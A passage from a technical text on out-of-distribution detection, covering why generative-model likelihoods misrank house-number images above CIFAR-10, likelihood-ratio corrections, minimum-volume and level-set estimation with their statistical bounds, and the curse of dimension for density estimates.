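Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value means a typical house number was about 10⁹⁹⁴ times denser than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Glow models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher density than images like those they were trained on. PixelCNN models and variational autoencoders, two other types of generative model, failed in the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher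 density than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and the problem was present throughout training. A version of Glow with the same volume term for every image also gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs. The volume term had seemed a likely cause because, without it, house numbers had a slightly lower density than the photographs.

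For this simpler version, they traced the gap to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. In the units they used, the variances of the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. An approximation to the model's log-density then predicts a higher average for the less variable set, whatever the model's parameters. This resembles the normal distribution with standard deviation 0.8 inside the one with standard deviation 1. Consistent with this explanation, reducing the contrast of images raised their density, and images of a single constant colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

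### Competing explanations of the failure

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that a model's typical set and its high-density region may differ. On this view, a model could describe its training data well and still give unfamiliar images a higher density.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead attribute the failures to errors in the estimated density and question the appeal to typical sets. According to Le Lan and Dinh, Zhang et al.'s argument assumes that normal and OOD images do not overlap. If so, the true density of normal images is zero at every OOD image in any coordinates, and a perfect model would not fail. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the density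 positive everywhere. But slight noise adds very little density far from the data, so noise alone cannot explain why house numbers have a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs.

In the flows that Kirichenko and colleagues studied, each layer keeps some of the pixel values and uses them to predict the rest. If the predictions are accurate, the layer can magnify the remaining errors without producing extreme values of z, which raises the density through the volume term. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer can predict many of them without any information about the object in the picture. A flow trained on clothing could predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as accurately.

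Maximising the density of the training images does not prevent a model from giving other images a high density. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, another has the same values at every training image and arbitrarily high values at any chosen finite set of other images. The training objective is the same for both, so the design of the network has to determine which kind training finds. When they explicitly trained flows to give one dataset a high density and another a low one, the flows could separate the two.

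Their experiments with modified networks support the view that estimation error matters. They restricted the part of each layer that makes the predictions so it could no longer simply copy local detail. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher density than digits, reversing the original order. The true density of clothing images does not depend on the network, so at least one of the two flows has the order wrong. The same change did not fully correct a flow trained on faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher density.

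Learned features helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to 1,792-dimensional features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Flows fitted to the features of house numbers or faces detected the other datasets with an AUROC close to 100%, but a flow fitted to CIFAR-10 features reached only 73% against house numbers. The original images have 3,072 dimensions, less than twice as many as the features, so high dimension alone cannot account for the failure on pixels.

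Even in feature space, a better density model is not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to ResNet-50 features of ImageNet images, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The fit to normal data worsened at every step, while OOD detection improved. They also report that a diffusion transformer, a newer type of image model, can fail badly as a detector when its training loss is the novelty score.

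Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen without estimation error. Let normal inputs have mean 0 and OOD inputs mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact normal density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so a detector based on it raises many of its false alarms on the left, where OOD inputs are rare. Its AUROC is 0.855. A model whose mean is wrongly placed far to the left ranks inputs from left to right, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. But a user would need to know where the OOD inputs are to prefer the wrong model to the exact density.

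### Likelihood ratios with a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the density ratio to bacterial DNA sequences. Researchers keep discovering new kinds of bacteria, so a classifier trained on known ones needs a way to reject the rest. A generative model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to a whole sequence, separated known from unknown bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a weak indicator of whether the bacterium is known.

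To correct for this, Ren and colleagues train a second model on altered copies of the training sequences. They replace a random 10–20% of the letters in most experiments, enough to destroy much of the structure specific to known bacteria while preserving general statistics. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p is the original model and p₀ is the background model. If both describe the general statistics equally well, that part cancels. A low value means that the sequence lacks the patterns specific to known bacteria. This improved detection on both sequences and images.

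The background model stands in for the unknown OOD distribution, so the method works only as well as the model approximates that distribution. Ren and colleagues tune the share of altered letters on a separate set of OOD inputs, or on simulated ones if no real ones are available. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik bring several such methods into one framework and argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method, not just a repair. Relative Mahalanobis distance applies a similar correction to learned features.

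### Turning level-set estimation into classification

A classifier can estimate the ratio of two densities without estimating either density. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) use this to turn level-set estimation into ordinary classification. The reference measure μ must be a probability distribution from which we can draw artificial points, such as the uniform distribution on a box. Let h be the density of P with respect to μ.

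1. Label all training inputs "normal". For each of them, draw λ points from μ on average and label these "artificial".
2. Near any point x, normal inputs and artificial points then occur in the ratio h(x) to λ.
3. The classifier with the fewest errors chooses the more common label at every x.
4. It therefore labels x "normal" where h(x) is above λ, which is the density level set.

In the voltage example with equally common zeros and ones, suppose μ is uniform between −10 and 10 volts. To recover the 95% minimum-volume set, we draw 584 artificial readings from μ for every 1,000 real ones. This gives 29.2 artificial readings per volt, which equals the expected number of real readings per volt where their probability density is at the critical level of 0.0292 per volt.

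The classification error is also a measure of the region's quality. If the classifier accepts a region C, its error rate is

[1 − (P(C) − λμ(C))]/(1+λ).

The expression in round brackets is the excess mass of C, so minimising the classification error is the same as maximising excess mass. We can also estimate this error on fresh normal inputs and fresh artificial points, which lets us compare detectors without real anomalies.

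Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, fix the mass rather than the level. They let the classifier flag at most a share α of normal inputs and minimise the share of artificial points it accepts, which is the region's volume. On five datasets with between 2 and 20 dimensions, this method was generally more reliable than a one-class support vector machine, which learns a region from normal data alone. In some cases it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on real examples of the other class, so assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed was adequate there.

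### Why uniform sampling fails in high dimensions

Suppose the normal data fill a ball in 20 dimensions, and we draw artificial points uniformly from the smallest cube around it. The ball fills only 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube, so we would need about 40 million points to expect one inside it. With a million points, the classifier will almost certainly be trained on none from inside the ball.

The classifier then has little information about where to put the boundary. Increasing the ball's radius by 20% multiplies its volume by 38, but we would still expect at most one of the million artificial points to fall inside it, so either boundary separates the two samples almost perfectly. In 768 dimensions, the ball fills roughly 10⁻⁸⁶⁸ of the cube, and no feasible number of artificial points would help.

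Davenport and colleagues propose two ways to place artificial points more usefully. "Thinning" draws more points than necessary and removes those that are too close together, which spreads the rest more evenly. This helps when there are few artificial points, but most of them are still far from the data. "Manifold sampling" picks a training input at random and draws a point from a sphere around it, whose radius is the average distance from a training input to its tenth-nearest neighbour. Thinning then evens out these points.

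Manifold sampling puts the artificial points where they can affect the boundary, but it also replaces the original reference measure. Volume is then measured within a thin layer around the training data, so the method assumes that anomalies lie close to normal inputs. This may be a better guess than a uniform distribution over a large cube, but the resulting region need not be the minimum-volume set for ordinary volume.

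### What this means for mass-volume curves

Clémençon and Thomas use mass-volume curves to rank novelty scores by accepted volume instead of by labelled anomalies, so the ranking depends on the coordinates. In the server example, one detector accepts gaps up to 2.996 seconds and the other accepts all gaps above 0.0513 seconds. In X, the first accepted region has length 2.996 and the second is infinitely long, so the first detector ranks better. In Y, the lengths are 0.975 and 0.776, so the second ranks better. A curve calculated from learned features has the same weakness, because its volumes depend on the coordinates the network learned.

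In practice, we estimate the volume of a complicated region by drawing points uniformly at random and counting how many fall inside. For the two balls in 20 dimensions, a million points would usually give an estimate of zero for the smaller ball and at or near zero for the larger, even though their volumes differ by a factor of 38.

Exact volumes would not solve the problem either. In the 768-dimensional example, the ball of radius 28.9 and the same ball with a hole in the middle have almost identical mass and volume, so they would look equally good in a mass-volume comparison. Yet the full ball catches almost none of the OOD inputs near radius 22.2, while the ball with the hole catches 99.9% of them.

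## Finding the smallest set in a chosen family

The most direct way to estimate a minimum-volume set is to search for the smallest region that holds a fraction 1−α of the sample. This fails if we allow every possible region, because tiny balls around the training inputs hold the whole sample and have almost no volume, but a fresh normal input will almost never fall inside one. We therefore search only a family of simple shapes, such as balls, ellipsoids or boxes, which we choose before looking at the data.

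The family has to be rich enough to contain a good region. Single intervals were too simple for the voltage example, which needed two intervals. But a richer family is also more likely to contain a small region that fits the sample by luck.

### Scott and Nowak's rule

Let P̂(G) be the share of the sample that falls in a region G. The rule that Scott and Nowak propose picks the region with the smallest volume among all those in the family that satisfy

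P̂(G) ≥ 1−α−φ.

Here φ is a tolerance for sampling error. It has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, P̂(G) is within φ of the true mass P(G) for every region in the family at once. Their Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the chosen region then has two properties:

- Its true mass is at least 1−α−2φ.
- Its volume is no larger than that of any region in the family with true mass at least 1−α.

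The proof is short. Suppose that all the sample shares are within φ of the true masses.

1. Let G* be the smallest region in the family with true mass at least 1−α. Its sample share is at least 1−α−φ, so the rule can choose it.
2. The rule chooses the smallest region available, so the chosen region is no larger than G*.
3. The chosen region has a sample share of at least 1−α−φ, so its true mass is at least 1−α−2φ.

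The proof assumes nothing about P, but it requires the sample shares to be accurate for every region in the family. For a single region fixed in advance, 50,000 inputs are plenty. If the region's true mass is 95%, the standard error of its sample share is 0.1 percentage points. But the rule searches for small regions with a high sample share, so it favours regions whose sample share exceeds their true mass.

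The volume is never too large under this guarantee, but the mass can fall short by 2φ, which causes extra false alarms. Scott and Nowak therefore also consider replacing φ in the rule with νφ, for any ν between −1 and 1. Setting ν = 0 gives the estimator that Polonik studied. Setting ν = −1 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with probability at least 1−δ, but the volume guarantee now compares the region with the best region of mass 1−α+2φ. In their simulations with a two-dimensional normal distribution and regions made of histogram cells, ν = 0 gave a smaller total error in volume and mass than ν = 1.

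Another version of the rule also chooses between families. It minimises the volume plus 2φ, where φ is larger for richer families, so it picks a more complicated shape only if that reduces the volume by more than it increases 2φ. Because the sum combines a volume with a probability, the choice depends on the units of volume. This is manageable when μ is uniform on a unit cube, as in their experiments, but awkward for features with no natural scale.

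### The bound in 768 dimensions

The tolerance depends on the family's VC dimension V, the size of the largest point set from which its members can pick out every subset. Intervals on a line have V = 2. They can pick out any subset of two points, but with three points they cannot pick out the outer two without the middle one. For a family with VC dimension V, Scott and Nowak use

φ = √(32(V ln n + ln(8/δ))/n).

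The table evaluates this for 768-dimensional features, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives √(V/n), the order of magnitude without the constants and the logarithm.

| Family | V in d dimensions | V at d = 768 | φ | √(V/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | d+1 | 769 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| Boxes with sides parallel to the axes | 2d | 1,536 | 3.3 | 0.18 |
| Ellipsoids | d(d+3)/2 | 296,064 | 45 | 2.4 |

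Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a tolerance of 2.3 is useless. At α = 5%, the theorem guarantees only that the chosen ball has a mass of at least 0.95−4.6, a negative number. With all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, φ is 0.54 and the guaranteed mass is still negative. Reducing φ to 0.01 takes about 5.5 billion images. The cautious version with ν = −1 requires a sample share of 1−α+φ, which cannot exceed 1, so at α = 5% it needs φ ≤ 0.05, which takes about 188 million images.

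Much of the problem comes from the constants. The factor √32 makes φ 5.7 times larger than √(V/n), and the logarithm contributes another factor of 3.3. Sharper versions of the inequality remove the logarithm. If φ were √(V/n), the guaranteed mass for balls would be about 70%, and reaching φ = 0.01 would take 7.7 million images. Loose constants also cause trouble in low dimensions. Scott and Nowak multiplied the tolerance by 0.01 for one family of tree-shaped regions in the plane because the original tolerance was too large to give meaningful results.

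### Weak bounds and bad regions

A region can be good even when its bound is useless. For one member of the family, the smallest ball that contains the whole sample, a different argument gives a much better result. At most d+1 of the sample points determine this ball, and removing any other point leaves it unchanged.

If we add a fresh normal input to the sample and draw the smallest ball around all n+1 points, the fresh input can lie outside the original ball only if it is one of the points that determine the new ball. There are at most d+1 such points. All n+1 points come from P, so each is equally likely to be the fresh one, and the fresh input lies outside the original ball with probability at most (d+1)/(n+1). With n = 50,000 and d = 768, the average false-alarm rate is at most 1.5%, whatever P is. The same argument gives a bound of 3.1% for the smallest box, which is determined by at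 most 2d points.

This argument covers only false alarms. The ball around the whole sample may be much larger than the smallest ball with 95% of P's mass, and a single stray input can inflate it.

Searching a rich family does cause some error, though far less than 2.3. Suppose P gives equal probability to the 769 corners of a regular simplex, the 768-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. In a sample of 50,000, each corner appears 65 times on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Some ball contains exactly the corners that appear more often than average, and its sample share is about 5 percentage points above its true mass. The smallest ball with 95% of the sample leaves out the 50 or so corners that appear least often. Its false-alarm rate is the total true probability of those corners, which is 6.5% instead of 5%.

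Ellipsoids can fail completely when there are too few points for the dimension. In 2,048 dimensions, any 2,048 points lie in a flat slice of the space, so an ellipsoid can contain them all with a volume as close to zero as we like. An ImageNet class has only about 1,200 images, so the smallest ellipsoid around 95% of their 2,048-dimensional ResNet-50 features has zero volume. If the features have a density, a detector using this ellipsoid flags every new image from the class as novel. Avoiding this requires more data or a restriction on the shape. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance usually restrict the shape by estimating one covariance matrix for all classes.

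### Finding the smallest ball

Even with enough data, we have to find the smallest region. This is easy for unions of histogram cells, because we can sort the cells by how many sample points they contain and add the fullest ones until the region holds enough of the sample. For balls, it is easy only if the ball must contain every point. If it may leave out 5% of them, we also have to choose which ones, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to leave out 50 points from 1,000. This problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any algorithm to solve every case in polynomial time.

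A simple rule is to search only balls centred on sample points and take the smallest one that holds enough of the sample. Its radius is at most twice that of the best ball with any centre. Any two points in the best ball are at most two radii apart, so a ball centred on one of its sample points needs at most twice the best radius to contain the others.

Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, study how much better an efficient algorithm can do. They prove that, if NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, no efficient algorithm that outputs a ball can guarantee a radius within a factor of 1+1/d^ε of the best, for any fixed ε > 0. Their own algorithm avoids this obstacle by outputting an ellipsoid:

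1. For each pair of sample points, draw the ball that is centred on the first and passes through the second. Discard balls that hold too few points. One of the remaining balls contains every sample point in the best ball and has at most twice its radius.
2. Within each remaining ball, find the directions in which the points vary most and compress the data along them by a factor of √d. The radius of the ball limits the total variance, so at most √d directions need this, or 27 when d = 768.
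3. Centre a new ball on the mean of the compressed points and enlarge it until it holds enough of them.
4. Undo the compression, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid. Keep the smallest ellipsoid found.

The mean in step 3 may be far from the centre of the best ball. But after compression the points vary little in any direction, including along the line from the mean to that centre. Most are therefore almost as close to the mean as to the centre, so a ball around the mean that is slightly larger than the best ball contains them.

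The guarantee gives up some coverage. If the best ball holds a share 1−α of the sample, the ellipsoid holds at least (1−γ)(1−α), where the user chooses the slack γ. In the latest version of the paper, the ellipsoid's volume is at most exp(√d) times that of the best ball, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first version had exp(d^(2/3)). The full exponent in the latest proof is

√d ln d + (2√d/γ)(1 + 2α/(1−α)).

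The table compares these guarantees at d = 768. The last column gives the increase in a ball's radius that would multiply its volume by the same factor.

| Guarantee | Volume factor | Equivalent radius factor |
|---|---|---|
| Balls centred on sample points | 10²³¹ | 2 |
| First version, exp(d^(2/3)) alone | 10³⁶ | 1.12 |
| Latest version, exp(√d) alone | 10¹² | 1.04 |
| Latest version, full exponent with α = γ = 5% | 10⁶¹² | 6.3 |

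With the full exponent, the guarantee at this dimension is weaker than the simple rule's. The improvement matters only for much larger d, although the algorithm may do better in practice than its guarantee.

Even the factor of 10¹² would affect detection. If, as before, normal inputs follow the standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, and OOD inputs follow a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.05, the 95% minimum-volume ball flags 61% of the OOD inputs. Multiplying its volume by exp(√d) increases its radius by only 3.7%, but the larger ball flags just 13% of them. It also flags only 0.1% of normal inputs. The user could therefore recover the lost detections by shrinking the ball until it flags 5% of normal inputs again, but resizing would not correct a badly placed centre or a badly chosen shape.

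The algorithm also needs a lot of data and computation. The sample size must be of order d²/γ², because the output is an ellipsoid and ellipsoids have a VC dimension of order d². At d = 768 and γ = 5%, d²/γ² is about 236 million. Each ordered pair of points gives a candidate ball, so even a sample of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion candidates.

Gao and colleagues obtain a much better result when the points inside the best ball vary about equally in all directions. For fixed α and γ, an efficient algorithm can then find a ball whose volume is within a constant factor of the best ball's. Features that vary mainly in a few directions are unlikely to meet this condition.

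### Finding the smallest ellipsoid

An ellipsoid, unlike a ball, can follow correlations between features. In 1985 Rousseeuw proposed the smallest ellipsoid around most of a sample as an outlier-resistant estimate of the data's centre and shape, and statisticians have used it since. The smallest ellipsoid around the whole sample is efficient to compute, but finding the smallest one that leaves out a share α of the points is again NP-hard.

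Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, explain why it is hard to approximate the smallest ellipsoid even roughly. If a lower-dimensional subspace contains a share 1−α of the points, the smallest ellipsoid containing that share has zero volume. An algorithm that always came within some finite factor of the smallest volume would have to return a zero-volume ellipsoid in this case, so its output would show whether such a subspace exists, which is NP-hard to decide.

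They therefore compare their algorithm only with ellipsoids whose longest axis is at most β times the shortest. The algorithm works in rounds. It uses the solution to the easy problem, enclosing all the remaining points, to decide which outliers to remove. For any κ between 0 and 1, the resulting ellipsoid has these guarantees:

- Its volume is at most (4β)^(2κ(d+1)) times that of the best ellipsoid.
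- It misses at most a share cα/κ of the sample, where c is a constant that does not depend on the data.

A smaller κ gives a tighter volume bound but a weaker coverage bound. With β = 10, κ = 0.1 and d = 768, the volume factor is about 10²⁴⁶, equivalent to making every axis 2.1 times as long. The ellipsoid may also miss 10c times as many points as intended. The paper gives evidence, based on a widely studied conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can avoid a dependence on β without losing coverage.

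A finite VC dimension is sufficient for learning a small region but not necessary. Convex sets have infinite VC dimension, so the bound on φ does not apply to them. But an ellipsoid can approximate any convex set, so the algorithm can find a region whose volume is provably close, in this loose sense, to that of the best convex set with bounded β.

### Boxes around clusters of features

Boxes take much less computation to fit. The smallest box around a set of features runs from the minimum to the maximum of each coordinate, so we can compute it in one pass through the data. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling used such boxes in 2020 to monitor neural networks. They split each class into clusters, drew a box around each cluster's features in one layer, and flagged an input if its features were outside every box for its predicted class. This gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a score that needs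 a threshold.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn this monitor into a novelty score:

1. Record the features from the layer before the class scores. Add three numbers for each channel of selected earlier layers: the smallest response, the largest response, and the share of positions in the image where the response is positive.
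2. Divide the training images of each class into clusters, using only the shares of positive responses. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images. The clustering method merges groups according to their two farthest members, which keeps the clusters compact.
3. Draw the smallest box around each cluster, using all the recorded numbers.
4. For a new input, count how many of its numbers lie outside each box for the predicted class. The lowest count is the novelty score.

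One variant of the score adds up how far the numbers lie outside the box instead of counting how many do. Another calculates the score for every class and averages the results, weighted by the network's predicted class probabilities.

The count is essential because the clusters are small. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so dividing it into 70 clusters leaves about 71 images in each. If a new image came from the same distribution as a cluster's images, each of its numbers would have about a 2/72 chance of falling outside the box. On average, about 14 of the 512 numbers in the last feature layer would do so. A detector that required every number to be inside would therefore flag nearly all normal images, while a threshold on the count can allow for some numbers outside the box.

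CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, so the clusters are smaller still and their extremes are less reliable. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that adding clusters slightly worsened near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 but improved detection on CIFAR-10.

Tests of the method followed the OpenOOD protocol, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The table gives average AUROC in per cent for the counting score and three other detectors. SCALE rescales the network's internal activations and does not use distances between features.

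| Detector | ImageNet far | ImageNet near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, predicted class only | 91.8 | 75.5 | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 95.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.2 | 71.1 | 93.0 | 90.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 86.4 | 77.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| SCALE | 96.5 | 81.4 | 86.4 | 84.8 |

The averaged score was the best of the distance-based detectors on ImageNet, but SCALE beat it on both groups. The boxes did best on the near sets with two transformer networks, where the averaged counting score reached 82.3% on ViT-B and 83.0% on Swin-T, against 80.1% and 79.0% for the best competing methods. The near-OOD averages include the contaminated SSB-hard set, so small differences between them are not reliable.

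The boxes account for only part of these results. Averaging over classes, which relies on the classifier's probabilities, added about three percentage points on ImageNet. The earlier layers also contributed. With only last-layer features, the boxes scored 92.5% on the CIFAR-10 far sets and 90.0% on the near sets, slightly below nearest-neighbour distance on both. On CIFAR-100, adding three earlier layers raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near-OOD images share local patterns such as edges and textures with the normal data, so the early layers add noise without helping to separate them.

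## Estimating the density first, and the cost of dimension

Searching a family of shapes works only if the family contains a good region. A plug-in estimator needs no such family. It estimates the density f from the sample and accepts every point where the estimate reaches a certain level, so the region can have any shape. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

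### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on each training input and averages the bumps:

f̂(x) = (1/(nh^d)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

The kernel K is the shape of the bump, usually a normal density, and the bandwidth h is its width. Dividing by h^d keeps the total probability at one. The plug-in level set at λ is the set of points where f̂(x) ≥ λ.

If we want the region to hold a mass of 1−α, we also have to estimate the level. *A comparative simulation study of data-driven methods for estimating density level sets* (Saavedra-Nieves, González-Manteiga and Rodríguez-Casal, 2014) describes two ways to do this. One integrates f̂ numerically to find the level whose region holds 1−α of the estimated probability. The other, which Hyndman proposed in 1996, takes the α-quantile of f̂(x₁), …, f̂(xₙ) as the level and needs no integration. The two gave similar results in simulations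 with 18 one-dimensional densities and samples of 1,600.

### Bias, variance and bandwidth

On average, a kernel estimate equals the true density blurred by the kernel. In the voltage example with equally common zeros and ones, the density at 4 volts is 0.199 per volt. With a normal kernel and h = 0.5 volts, the estimate there averages 0.178, which is 11% too low. Halving h reduces this bias to 3%, but the estimate then depends on fewer readings, so its standard error for a sample of 1,000 rises from 0.009 to 0.014.

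The best compromise depends on how smooth the density is. A density with smoothness β = 1 changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. With β = 2, its slope also changes no faster than that. The error rate follows in four steps:

1. The average of f̂(x) is a weighted average of f over a window of width h around x. If f has smoothness β, this differs from f(x) by at most a constant times h^β. (For β = 2, the slope cancels because the kernel is symmetric. A larger β requires kernels that are negative in places.)
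2. The window's volume is proportional to h^d, so it contains a number of training inputs proportional to nh^d.
3. A random count of N typically varies by about √N, so chance adds an error of order 1/√(nh^d).
4. The total error is of the smallest order when the two parts match, h^β = 1/√(nh^d). This gives h = n^(−1/(2β+d)) and an error of order n^(−β/(2β+d)).

The table gives this rate for β = 2 and n = 50,000, ignoring constants. A factor of 1 would mean that 50,000 inputs are no better than a single input.

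| Dimensions | Rate factor | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 5.7 times as much |
| 12 | 0.26 | 2⁸ = 256 times |
| 50 | 0.67 | 2²⁷, about 130 million times |
| 768 | 0.97 | 2³⁸⁶, about 10¹¹⁶ times |

More smoothness would help, but reaching even the rate n^(−1/4) in 768 dimensions would require a density with smoothness β = 384, which is unrealistic.

For a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, the bandwidth h can be at most about 0.15 if the average estimate at a typical input is to be within 10% of the true density. A new input from the same distribution is typically about 36 away from the closest of 50,000 training inputs. That is more than 200 bandwidths, so the estimate at the new input is practically zero.

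Hyndman's quantile then fails because every training input lies under its own bump. This makes f̂ much higher at every training input than at any new one, so the detector flags every new input. Leaving out each input's own bump when calculating its density fixes this, as does setting the threshold on a separate calibration set.

A calibrated detector needs only the ranking of inputs, which can be useful even when the density estimate is very inaccurate. With a normal kernel and a very small bandwidth h, the term for the nearest training input dominates the sum, so the detector ranks inputs by their distance to that nearest training input. When h is very large, it ranks them by their distance to the sample mean. If either ranking detects novel inputs well, that is evidence that the distance is informative, but not that the detector has estimated the density.

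### From density errors to level-set errors

Estimating a level set doesn't require an accurate density estimate everywhere. Where the density f is far from the level λ, it is enough to know whether f is above or below λ. Rigollet and Vert (2009) use this in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* to find how quickly plug-in sets improve with more data.

Their margin condition describes how steeply the density crosses the level λ. The region where the density is within ε of λ, but not equal to it, must have volume at most a constant times ε^θ. (They write γ for θ.) If the density crosses λ at a steady slope, θ = 1, but θ is smaller if the density flattens out as it approaches λ, because this region is then larger.

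Suppose the density estimate is wrong by at most ε. Only points with a density within ε of λ can end up on the wrong side, and their volume is of order ε^θ. Each unit of misplaced volume costs at most ε of excess mass, so the total loss is of order ε^(1+θ). Substituting the density's error rate for ε gives a loss of order

n^(−(1+θ)β/(2β+d)).

The misplaced volume itself shrinks at a rate with exponent θβ/(2β+d), up to a logarithmic factor. Rigollet and Vert prove that no estimator can improve on either rate across all densities that meet their conditions.

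With θ = 1 and β = 2, the factor for excess mass is the square of the one in the table. This squared factor is 0.067 in 12 dimensions but still 0.95 in 768. Assuming a steeper crossing does not solve this, because if β is at least 1 and θ is above 1, either the level set or its complement has no interior, which excludes any ordinary normal region.

Tsybakov instead makes assumptions about the boundary of the level set. He considers regions that we can describe by a centre and a radius in every direction, where the radius varies smoothly. His estimator maximises excess mass directly, so the density may be rough elsewhere. The best possible rate for the misplaced volume is

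n^(−b/((2a+1)b+d−1)),

where b is the smoothness of the boundary. The number a describes how the density leaves the level. It is 1 for a steady slope and 0 for a jump.

With b = 2, a steady slope gives a factor of 0.28 in 12 dimensions and 0.97 in 768. A jump improves the factor to 0.19 in 12 dimensions but leaves it at 0.97 in 768. Skipping the density estimate therefore does not avoid the problem. The radius can differ from one direction to another, and the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d. A ball has only d+1 parameters, so its error depends on √(d/n) instead.

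An estimated region with little misplaced volume can still include a tiny island far from the normal data, and the detector would accept every anomaly there. Singh, Scott and Nowak (2009), in *Adaptive Hausdorff Estimation of Density Level Sets*, therefore measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set. A small Hausdorff distance rules out distant islands, but it is not sufficient by itself. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2019), in *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, note that the sample points alone converge to the support in Hausdorff distance, although they would be useless as an accepted region.

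### Estimating the support

Some of the earliest work on novelty detection estimated the support rather than a level set. In 1980, Devroye and Wise proposed a simple method for detecting when a manufacturing process goes out of control. It draws a ball of radius r around each training input and accepts any input inside at least one ball, which is the same as thresholding the distance to the nearest training input. The accepted region is also a plug-in set, since it consists of the points where f̂ is above zero when the kernel is constant inside a ball of radius r and zero outside it.

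Cuevas and Fraiman developed the general plug-in version in 1997, in *A plug-in approach to support estimation*. They estimate the support as the set of points where the density estimate f̂ exceeds a small threshold, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A normal kernel makes f̂ positive everywhere, so without the threshold the estimated support would be the whole space.

The support can be easier to estimate than a level set, because one training input is enough to show that its location is in the support. In Tsybakov's rate for the support, the factor 2a+1 becomes a+1, where a now describes how the density falls to zero at the edge. The term d−1 remains, so the smaller factor makes almost no difference in 768 dimensions.

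### Do deep features have a low intrinsic dimension?

The usual objection to these rates is that they should use the data's intrinsic dimension instead of d. A 768-dimensional feature may vary in only a few directions around any given point, just as a curve in three-dimensional space runs in only one direction at each point. If the intrinsic dimension is 12, the table's factor might be 0.26 instead of 0.97.

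We can estimate the intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a surface of dimension d₀, the number of training inputs within distance r of a point grows roughly as r^d₀. If the radius must grow by 6% to include 20 neighbours instead of 10, the estimate is ln 2/ln 1.06, or about 12.

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of representations in trained image classifiers. It was orders of magnitude below the number of units in each layer, rising in the early layers and falling towards the last ones. Untrained networks and networks trained on random labels did not show this pattern. Principal component analysis, which fits flat subspaces, did not reveal the low dimension, so the representations probably lie on curved surfaces.

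The pattern is less simple in transformers, where the last layer does not always have the lowest intrinsic dimension. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues studied models trained on images and on protein sequences. The intrinsic dimension rose in the first layers and fell sharply in the middle ones, then either stayed about level or rose to a second, shallower peak.

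Neighbour counts also underestimate the dimension when it is high. For 50,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, comparing the distances to the 10th and 20th neighbours gives an estimate of about 155. The error is smaller in low dimensions, but an estimate of 30 can still come from a normal distribution with about 50 dimensions. These estimates are good evidence that the features do not vary equally in all directions, but weaker evidence for a particular value of d₀.

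The relevant sample may also be smaller than n. If the ImageNet classes occupy separate regions, only about 1,200 images help estimate the density around a given input, and the rate factor with d₀ = 12 is 0.41.

### Do density estimates adapt to it?

Low intrinsic dimension helps only if the estimator can benefit from it without knowing the surface. *Uniform Convergence of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume Dimension* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2018) proves that kernel density estimates can benefit in this way. The paper's volume dimension is the supremum of the exponents v for which a small ball of radius r has probability at most a constant times r^v, wherever its centre is. It equals d for a bounded density on the whole d-dimensional space, and d₀ for a bounded density on a well-behaved surface of dimension d₀.

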